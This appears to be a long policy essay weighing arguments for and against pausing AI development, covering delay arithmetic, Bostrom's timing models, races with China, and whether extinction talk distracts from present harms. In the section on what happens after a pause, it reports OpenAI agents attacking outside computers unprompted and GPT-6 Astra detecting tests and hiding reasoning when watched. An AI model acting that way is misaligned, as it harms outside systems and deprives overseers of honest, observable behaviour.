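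A reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a ban, also in Persuasion, adds that AI might prevent other catastrophes. The same system that could design a deadly virus could design a vaccine against it, and AI might help with asteroids or runaway climate change. The writer finds the usual warning much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity". That is a good reminder that extinction risks exist without AI, but a technology likely to save us from one disaster can still have a serious chance of causing another. Miotti's ban would also leave vaccine software legal unless it had to be superintelligent to work. The writer supports regulation, with independent experts testing and approving the more powerful systems.

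### How much safety a year would have to buy

A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose AI could prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths, and that extinction would cost *N* lives. A year's delay then costs *f* × 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by Δ*p*, it saves Δ*p* × *N* lives on average. The two are equal when

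Δ*p* = (*f* × 60 million) / *N*

| Deaths AI could prevent in a year | Lives lost in an extinction | Fall in risk at which a year's delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 million | 8.2 billion people now alive | 0.73 percentage points |
| A tenth, or 6 million | 8.2 billion people now alive | 0.07 percentage points |
| All 60 million | 10^16, counting future people | 6 in a billion |

The 10^16 figure comes from assuming that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each person lives for a century.

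Someone who counts all those future people will accept almost any delay that reduces the risk. For someone who counts only the living, the answer depends on how quickly safety improves. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median AI researcher in a large survey put the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 15 to 20 percent. To justify the wait in the first row, a year's work would have to remove about a seventh of the risk if the risk is 5 percent, but removing less than a twenty-fifth would be enough if it is 20 percent. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about delay because they expect safety research to make different amounts of progress.

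The calculations count every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If a cure gave each of them another ten years, and everyone alive would lose forty years in an extinction, the first figure would fall from 0.73 to about 0.18. But if the cure gave people centuries, everyone else would lose those centuries in an extinction too, and the figure would go back to 0.73.

We also don't know what *f* is, or how long it would take to turn a discovery into a treatment. Even if clinical trials are slow, delay could do harm, because starting a year late could move the whole schedule back a year. The most important omission is the possibility that delay might not lower the risk at all. If a pause makes AI more dangerous, as some opponents believe, no value of *N* can justify it.

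### Bostrom's patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this trade-off in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small fraction of what extinction would. He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He added that anyone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry.

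Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this second view, which he calls person-affecting. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, because some 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, they permanently keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

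Bostrom's next model allows for waiting to make AI safer, with safety research removing a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. A long wait then makes sense only if the risk starts high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research leaves little to gain from waiting. In most versions of the model, the best delay is a few years at most. Bostrom opposes an early halt more than he opposes pausing. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers will learn most when they can test the system itself.

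One of Bostrom's simplifications favours launching early. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he gives everyone a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year. That implies about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number, because real deaths are concentrated in old age. If the risk from AI starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in his basic model is to launch at once. With the real death rate, it is to wait about five years, or somewhat less because today's population will age. The cruder sum above also favours waiting the first year, since that removes a full percentage point of risk and a reduction of 0.73 points would be enough.

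A deeper objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets *x* stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the 97 percent rule permits a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years, because the average comes to 42 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. If a lottery picked the survivors, each person's prospects would be the same as in the original gamble, so someone who rejects the lottery has to explain why the gamble is better, or admit that life expectancy isn't all that matters. The people whom a superintelligence would put at risk also haven't been asked, unlike the heart patient, who chooses his own operation.

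The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom qualifies his headline number in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he stresses that he has set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that nobody could choose the best timeline without considering it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than that, so safer methods might only encourage them to go ahead sooner.

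### Would AI successors count?

Many supporters of delay belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they often rely on the future lives in the table's last row. Some critics within the movement object that although a large asteroid could end civilisation, a superintelligence that killed us would still exist afterwards and might build another. Utilitarians are supposed to count well-being wherever it occurs, so if the AI systems had lives worth living, the future would keep most of its value, and the loss would be the 8.2 billion people alive now. The break-even figure for a year's delay would then return to 0.73 percentage points.

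These critics conclude that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species rather than on utilitarian grounds, and they compare this preference to favouring one nation over another. They agree that killing everyone alive would be terrible for those people, but they regard the replacement of humans by AI as similar to one generation replacing another.

One reply from supporters of delay is that the AI systems might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being. Even a 1 percent chance of this puts 10^14 lives at stake on average, and the benefits of a year's delay then equal its harms if it lowers the risk by 6 in ten million. The critics answer that the AI future might just as well be better than ours, and that nobody has shown which is more likely. This answer is fair, but it means that a utilitarian has to estimate what such systems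 would feel and want, rather than assume that their lives would be as good as ours.

Delay also leaves open a future with both humans and machines, if developers learn to build AI safely. A utilitarian should prefer that future to one that begins with eight billion killings. The comparison with generations fails here too, because children don't normally kill their parents.

Supporters can also admit that they aren't utilitarians. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can object to the killing whether or not the killers will be happy. She can't appeal to the 10^16 future lives as freely as a utilitarian does, but she hardly needs to if eight billion people would be killed.

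### The freedom to build

Writing, training and selling a program are ordinary uses of freedom, and in a free society the state has to justify stopping them. In the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill, it may stop them to prevent harm to others, but not merely because a majority disapproves. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, applies a similar principle. It allows the state to restrict people's private use of computing only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

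Mill's principle alone doesn't settle much, because supporters of restriction say they *are* preventing harm. The disagreement is about how much proof they need. In a 2023 online debate among effective altruists, one opponent of a pause argued that governments let most new technologies go ahead, so anyone who wants an exception must clearly show that it would do more good than harm. But governments require drug companies and nuclear operators to prove safety first.

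In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of the argument, writing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject, and that estimates of extinction risk are such beliefs. Forecasters can check a probability of rain against thousands of earlier days, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. But people can reasonably reject a low estimate too, and if the state may not act on any disputed estimate, it effectively acts as though the risk were small.

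Enforcing a restriction could also threaten liberty. To check that nobody is training a forbidden model, inspectors have to know what people do with large numbers of chips, and they will have more people to watch as training gets cheaper. In the 2023 debate, opponents feared that a body strong enough to police the whole world might become a permanent tyranny, a danger Bostrom also lists. For now, inspectors could mostly leave private citizens alone, because training a leading model takes huge data centres that only a few companies own. They would have to watch private citizens too if a ban lasted long enough for similar training to become possible on ordinary computers.

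### Who can afford to wait?

Bostrom also argues from fairness. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble on superintelligence, and they are less able to wait for better odds. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, therefore implies that society should move sooner. Ten years of caution would benefit a healthy forty-year-old with a good job at the expense of a dying woman who can't wait that long.

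This argument is a serious challenge to campaigners, many of whom live comfortably in rich countries. But it concerns poor people's interests rather than their consent. Poor people would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and they have even less influence over Californian companies than Americans do. They may not get the benefits quickly, either. Effective combinations of HIV drugs transformed treatment in rich countries from 1996, yet by 2003 only about 100,000 of the millions of people who needed them in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them.

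Existing AI can help where doctors are scarce. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, and the researchers did not find a significant difference in patient outcomes. A pause on new training would still allow clinics to use that software.

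Governments also complain that a limit on new systems could preserve the lead of the countries that already have powerful ones, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed only five states to keep nuclear weapons. In October 2023 the Chinese government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and condemned exclusive groups that obstruct others. Kenya or Bangladesh could make this complaint with more justification, since China already has substantial AI capabilities. A treaty could meet much of the complaint by giving poorer members access to existing models and a vote on when the restriction ends.

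### When only the careful stop

Many people who fear AI oppose particular pauses because they expect them to backfire. In the simplest case, one worried company stops, and its competitors overtake it and build the dangerous system anyway, with less care.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that precautions take money and time, so a company can take them only if it is ahead and faces limited competition. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take greater risks to stay in front. Decker's post carries a sponsor's message from Mechanize, an AI company, though he says that his views are independent of it. Rodriguez, who wants a slowdown, also says that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor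 released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objected in 2026 to asking careful companies to stop alone. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he reasons that a global pause probably won't happen, and that our chances would then depend on having people in the leading companies who take the danger seriously. Persuading those people to leave would make that fallback worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, accepts that extreme versions of the strategy could do this. But he rejects the excuse that someone else will build the technology anyway, and thinks resignations help warn the public.

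In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a pause that avoids much of the problem. A leading company would announce that it had stopped working on new capabilities, move its staff to safety research and products, and invite others to join. If they didn't, it would resume training, having lost a few months of its lead. Irving admits that companies are bad at keeping such promises, because someone has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others are following. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long.

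The argument that restriction backfires by giving less careful competitors the lead is strong against a long halt by one company, but it doesn't apply to a law that binds every company in a country, because such a law removes the advantage of being careless. Opponents of such a law have to argue instead that competitors abroad will not stop.

### The duty to win

Opponents who describe AI development as a race usually name China as the competitor. Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. According to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), President Trump stressed competition with China when the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for slower progress in September 2026. The moral argument is roughly that whoever leads in AI will have great power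 over everyone else and an authoritarian government would abuse it, so a democracy that holds back is failing the people who would have to live under that power.

The premise about authoritarian rule is reasonable, since people in Xinjiang already live under intrusive digital surveillance. But the argument works only if the winner can control what it builds and the rival would really keep going. Carlsmith used invented numbers to show how a country that wrongly expects its rival to race can make both less safe. The frame also supports restricting the other side. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and many people who want America to win approve of that but object to restraining their own companies.

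A separate objection is that a treaty restricting AI may not hold. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* supports this with the record of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Five states had recognised nuclear arsenals when it came into force, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The article argues that American allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States protected them, and that hostile states ignored the treaty.

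The record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks better when compared with what people expected at the time. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, so they did not break it. But even a much better record might not be enough for AI, since a single violation of a superintelligence ban could be fatal. Supporters can reply, as Miotti does, that large data centres are hard to hide. A ban that failed after ten years might still give researchers the time they need. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a ban and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

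Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, likens campaigners for restricting AI to Americans who wanted to freeze nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The comparison is less damaging than Rothman intends, because the freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop together and to verify it, which answers the charge that only one side would disarm.

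### What happens after a pause

Opponents in the 2023 debate thought a pause could make AI more dangerous even if everyone stopped, partly because safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems. They pointed out that before 2020, when there was nothing like a general AI system to study, researchers produced a lot of theory that later proved useless. A pause, they argued, would put researchers in a similar position.

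The argument that a pause would hold back safety research was stronger in 2023, when researchers would have been stuck with GPT-4 and could say that its developers already controlled it fairly well. A pause now would leave them with much more capable systems that nobody fully controls. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers without being asked to. Rodriguez reports that testers of GPT-6 Astra found it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Researchers could study these problems for years without a new model.

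Opponents also worry about a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up while training is on hold. The 2023 opponents estimated that the amount of computation a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, companies could jump straight to far larger systems, with less chance to catch mistakes along the way.

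Two dozen researchers have since proposed a ten-year pause meant to prevent this. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of them, explains that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones. People would keep the benefits of today's AI, and the stock of training chips would not grow. The plan depends on chips that run models efficiently but are very bad at training them, and on a few manufacturers agreeing to make nothing else, and engineers would have ten years to look for a way around it.

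A premature pause might also discredit the idea of pausing. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined that campaigners call for a pause, companies ignore them and release GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7, and nothing terrible happens. Nobody would then listen when a dangerous system arrived. So far, OpenAI has released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and calls for restraint have instead become much louder, though partly because something alarming did happen in July. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that nobody can stop at exactly the moment it becomes necessary, and that one successful pause would show people that another was possible.

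Some opponents fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to warn that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". According to the essay, AI advances because computing gets steadily cheaper and investors keep spending more. That investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. In wolajacy's opinion, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Bostrom suggests that a pause might also become permanent if healthy people with decades to live always make the decision, since they will always have a reason to wait a little longer.

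Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to take seriously this fear that restriction would be permanent. She compares it to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is so wonderful, she says, people won't forget about it. Human cloning is a partial counterexample, because many countries banned it decades ago and show no sign of lifting the bans. But far more people want a cure for cancer than ever wanted a clone.

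The fear that a ban would become permanent is hard to reconcile with the claim that any ban would collapse as rivals cheated, unless the two are presented as alternatives. Either the ban fails and careless developers get ahead, or it succeeds and the state has the power to make it permanent. The opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate argued this way. This position is consistent, but a treaty with a fixed end date and weaker enforcement might neither collapse nor become permanent.

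### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the picture of AI that most of these arguments share. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. Inventions can arrive quickly, but organisations take a long time to use them well. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

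Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, concentrate power in a handful of companies, and leave everyone else unpractised at dealing with attacks if a system spreads beyond those companies. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening network defences and requiring companies to report accidents, so that a harmful system does less damage whoever has it.

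If they are right, Andreessen is wrong about how urgent AI is. If hospitals take twenty years to adopt a new tool, it won't save 60 million people in its first year, and hospitals could spend a one-year pause learning to use the AI they already have. The pause would do much less harm than the first row of the table suggests. It would also achieve less, since on this view there was little risk of extinction anyway.

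The attack by OpenAI's agents raises doubts about the claim that people will stay in control, although Narayanan and Kapoor could treat it as an ordinary computer security failure with ordinary remedies. The remedies they prefer are also useful to people who disagree with them. Better defences protect a hospital against both criminals and machines acting on their own, and nobody has to halt a training run to install them.

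## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some of the sharpest critics of framing AI as an extinction risk want stricter rules for AI companies. They study the harm AI already does to people, such as artists whose work companies copy and moderators exposed to traumatic material. They think warnings about superintelligence help the companies responsible for that harm. Their dispute with researchers who worry about extinction began before ChatGPT, but the 2023 pause letter made it much more intense.

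### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and warned about biased training data and the costs of ever larger models. They did not want their paper used to support the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

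The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded, published the four researchers' joint reply three days after the letter. In it, they accuse the letter of ignoring several harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduces prejudice and pollutes the supply of information, and a few people gain power over everyone else (DAIR, 2023). The accusation is slightly unfair, because the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, though as future dangers.

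The two texts disagree most about the cause of the problem. The pause letter warned of powerful "digital minds". According to Bender and her colleagues, such language makes people trust chatbots too much and blame the software for decisions that companies made. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to take responsibility for their products' output. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology executives should not decide these things, but didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley funding to decide them either. Like the letter's argument, theirs was about consent, but it gave more attention to the people most affected, who they thought should have a say, such as gig workers, artists and migrants whom governments track at borders.

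The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people was already familiar. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because books on it contain wonderful stories, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind the warnings

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. They trace the ambition to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of our most important moral tasks. Many people in these movements hope that technology will radically enhance human beings, who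 will settle space and perhaps live in enormous numbers as software.

According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, this way of thinking is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. There is a historical connection through Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's distinction between an older eugenics, which tried to control who had children, and a second wave, which looks to genetic engineering and leaves more of the choice to individuals.

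Gebru and Torres argue that people who warn about AGI and people who want to build it quickly mostly want the same utopia and disagree about how dangerous getting there would be. This describes some of them well. Nick Bostrom, for example, has warned about superintelligence for decades and has also calculated how many lives we might lose by reaching it late.

But the history of a belief doesn't tell us whether it is true, and Huxley's views on breeding have no bearing on whether a system that nobody can control would kill everyone. The thesis also fits the campaign less well than it did in 2023, since Pope Leo, Bernie Sanders and the evangelical Johnnie Moore do not hope to become software. It is more useful for explaining why people founded certain companies than for dismissing the warning.

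Gebru and Torres's practical advice is closer to that of people who warn of extinction than their tone suggests. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting an apparently all-knowing one. Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build AI tools instead of general, autonomous systems is very similar. He fears that such systems might kill us, while Gebru and Torres object to the ideology and the concentration of power behind them. A legislator could act on the advice without choosing between these reasons.

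### Three things "distraction" might mean

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't answer the charge that people have limited attention and are using it badly.

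The charge combines claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- **Concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Resources:** extinction takes money and officials' time that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- **Profit:** talk of extinction makes AI companies look more important and raises their value.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a frightened public might worry about all of AI's harms while its government funds only one kind of research.

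### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and balanced each sample by sex and ideology.

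Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

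The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some results will look impressive by chance, so the last column corrects for this. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in average rating | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
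| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, though only one rise was statistically convincing. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

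The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Contrast could explain it, since a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The larger third study didn't find the effect again. Its 95 percent confidence interval, estimated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as big as the earlier one is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

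A more important limit of the experiments is that participants rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm a high score even if the harms compete for their attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. Participants also answered right after seeing one set of headlines, which may tell us little about the effect of seeing such headlines for three years.

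*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They take the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention have shifted away from present harms. Even if people can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, a regulator with ten technical staff has to decide what each of them will work on.

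### Where the money and the laws went

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the case for distraction more formally than most of its supporters have:

- Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate about future systems.
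- If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
- So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about, so Hoes and Gilardi's results leave this argument untouched. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.)

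Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence about politicians from the United States. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not cover smaller systems that might be just as harmful. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede that there is some competition, since someone worried about bias may want developers to clean the training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

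The evidence on the other side is substantial. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, the passage of SB 1047 by the legislature, and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute. The paper dates this money to 2024, when the press reported on it, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in cryptocurrency in 2021. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the strongest form of the accusation. It argues that governments are devoting attention and money to governing a machine that does not exist, and that they cannot design ways to govern it until it does. It also argues that the public is accepting present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse, though Hoes and Gilardi's participants showed no sign of doing so.

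Donors have clearly funded work on extinction risk. To show that this money was diverted, critics would have to show that it would otherwise have gone to present harms. That seems doubtful for Buterin's gift, since a donor who fears extinction will not necessarily pay for research on biased hiring software instead. Diversion is more plausible for civil servants' time, because a government has a limited number of people who understand AI. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is one of the clearest cases of an official body narrowing its work towards the gravest dangers. But ministers spoke mainly of crime and national security, so talk of extinction can explain only part of the change.

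Present harms have received considerable political attention since Swoboda and colleagues wrote, even as warnings of extinction grew louder. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), who criticise those warnings, provide the best evidence of this in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American elections of November 2026, and that places including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand temporarily halted construction. They also mention a British law against AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse, a Colorado law on automated decisions, and a European duty, in effect since August 2026, to label AI-generated content. Talk of extinction may still have drawn some attention away, because legislators might have done even more without it.

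Talk of extinction may not be the reason some present harms get little attention. *Brainrot* (2026) looks at why companies and researchers neglect two of them, addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. On its account, effort goes to other present harms for reasons that include the law, commercial incentives and how easy a harm is to identify. For example, a company works on hate speech because regulations cover it. Loss of skill is harder to identify because nobody can easily point to the moment when a student stopped being able to write an essay.

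The two kinds of harm may also be connected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing systems can make a catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. They compare this to a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push governments to build weapons that would. Similarly, AI could strengthen a government's surveillance of its citizens, worsen rivalry between countries, or spread so much false information that a society responds badly to the next pandemic. If so, some work on present harms is also work on preventing extinction. The two efforts would still compete for staff, because the most useful project for one will often not be the most useful for the other.

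Settling the claim that talk of extinction diverts resources from present harms would require tracking the budgets and staff of regulators and foundations over several years, and comparing those that adopted the extinction frame with similar ones that did not. Swoboda and colleagues rely instead on search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations, which show only that interest in present harms did not collapse. ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, so interest in present harms could have held up even if talk of extinction drew some attention away from them.

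### Does alarm sell AI?

The claim about profit is the most suspicious of the three, and Luccioni and LaCroix give it its fullest recent defence. Sasha Luccioni studies AI's environmental effects and used to work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Travis LaCroix is a philosopher. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- "AI" has no single referent. People use it for statistical methods, particular models, apps, data centres and machines that exist only in fiction.
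- Public alarm nevertheless treats AI as one thing that acts by itself.
- A company that seems to be building such a thing looks powerful, and can present its own failures as the machine's behaviour.
- So alarm about AI serves the companies, even when protesters voice it.

The first step is right, and it matters in practice. Luccioni and LaCroix cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in 2026 that we would burn a lot more fossil fuel in the next four or five years and also told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". The programs that help climate scientists are mostly small and predictive, while the new data centres mainly serve large language models, which use far more energy and have done little for the climate. By calling both "AI", Huang can use the benefits of the small programs to excuse the emissions of the language models. This is their best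 example, although it concerns a promise about AI's benefits rather than a warning about its dangers.

They go too far when they conclude that policy intended to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. The word "vehicle" covers both bicycles and petrol tankers, so legislators specify which ones they mean. ControlAI's draft bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to British security. That definition has other problems, but it doesn't depend on the word "AI". Their criticism applies better to the summary of Sanders's bill, because its definition might cover systems already on sale.

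The evidence for the second step is mixed. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protesters who carry pictures of killer robots and surveillance cameras next to figures for the water that chatbots use, and take this as a sign of confusion. The protesters could equally be a coalition of people who each know what they object to but object to different things. The vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on a research institute in Montréal, for example, were clear that they objected to data centers.

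Their third step lists several ways alarm might benefit AI companies. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful, which attracts investors. Expensive licences and safety rules may keep out smaller competitors. And if only insiders understand the danger, governments will let them decide how to respond, so engineers instead of voters will settle questions about energy and working conditions.

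All of this could happen, but Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure it. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, after 2022. They think the simpler explanation is that people had tried ChatGPT, which encouraged investors and frightened researchers at the same time. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually play down the risks of their products. This shows that companies can dominate policy without talking about extinction, but it also makes it odd that AI companies stress the risks of their own products. They may do so out of honest fear or as marketing, and a chief executive could have both motives.

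A researcher could test whether prominent warnings benefit AI companies by checking whether the companies raise more money, or their listed partners' shares rise, just after a warning. Alarm can also work against the companies. It helped produce SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, and bills in two countries that would imprison people for building the kind of AI these companies say they want to build.

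### Is it a moral panic?

Luccioni and LaCroix call the result a moral panic, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat to society's values that exceeds the actual harm. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. At Easter 1964 some of them scuffled and broke windows in the seaside town of Clacton. Newspapers wrote as if they had wrecked the town. Politicians and magistrates condemned a decline in morals, experts offered diagnoses, and Parliament passed a tougher law on malicious damage. Cohen called the young people folk devils because others could blame them for social changes that worried them.

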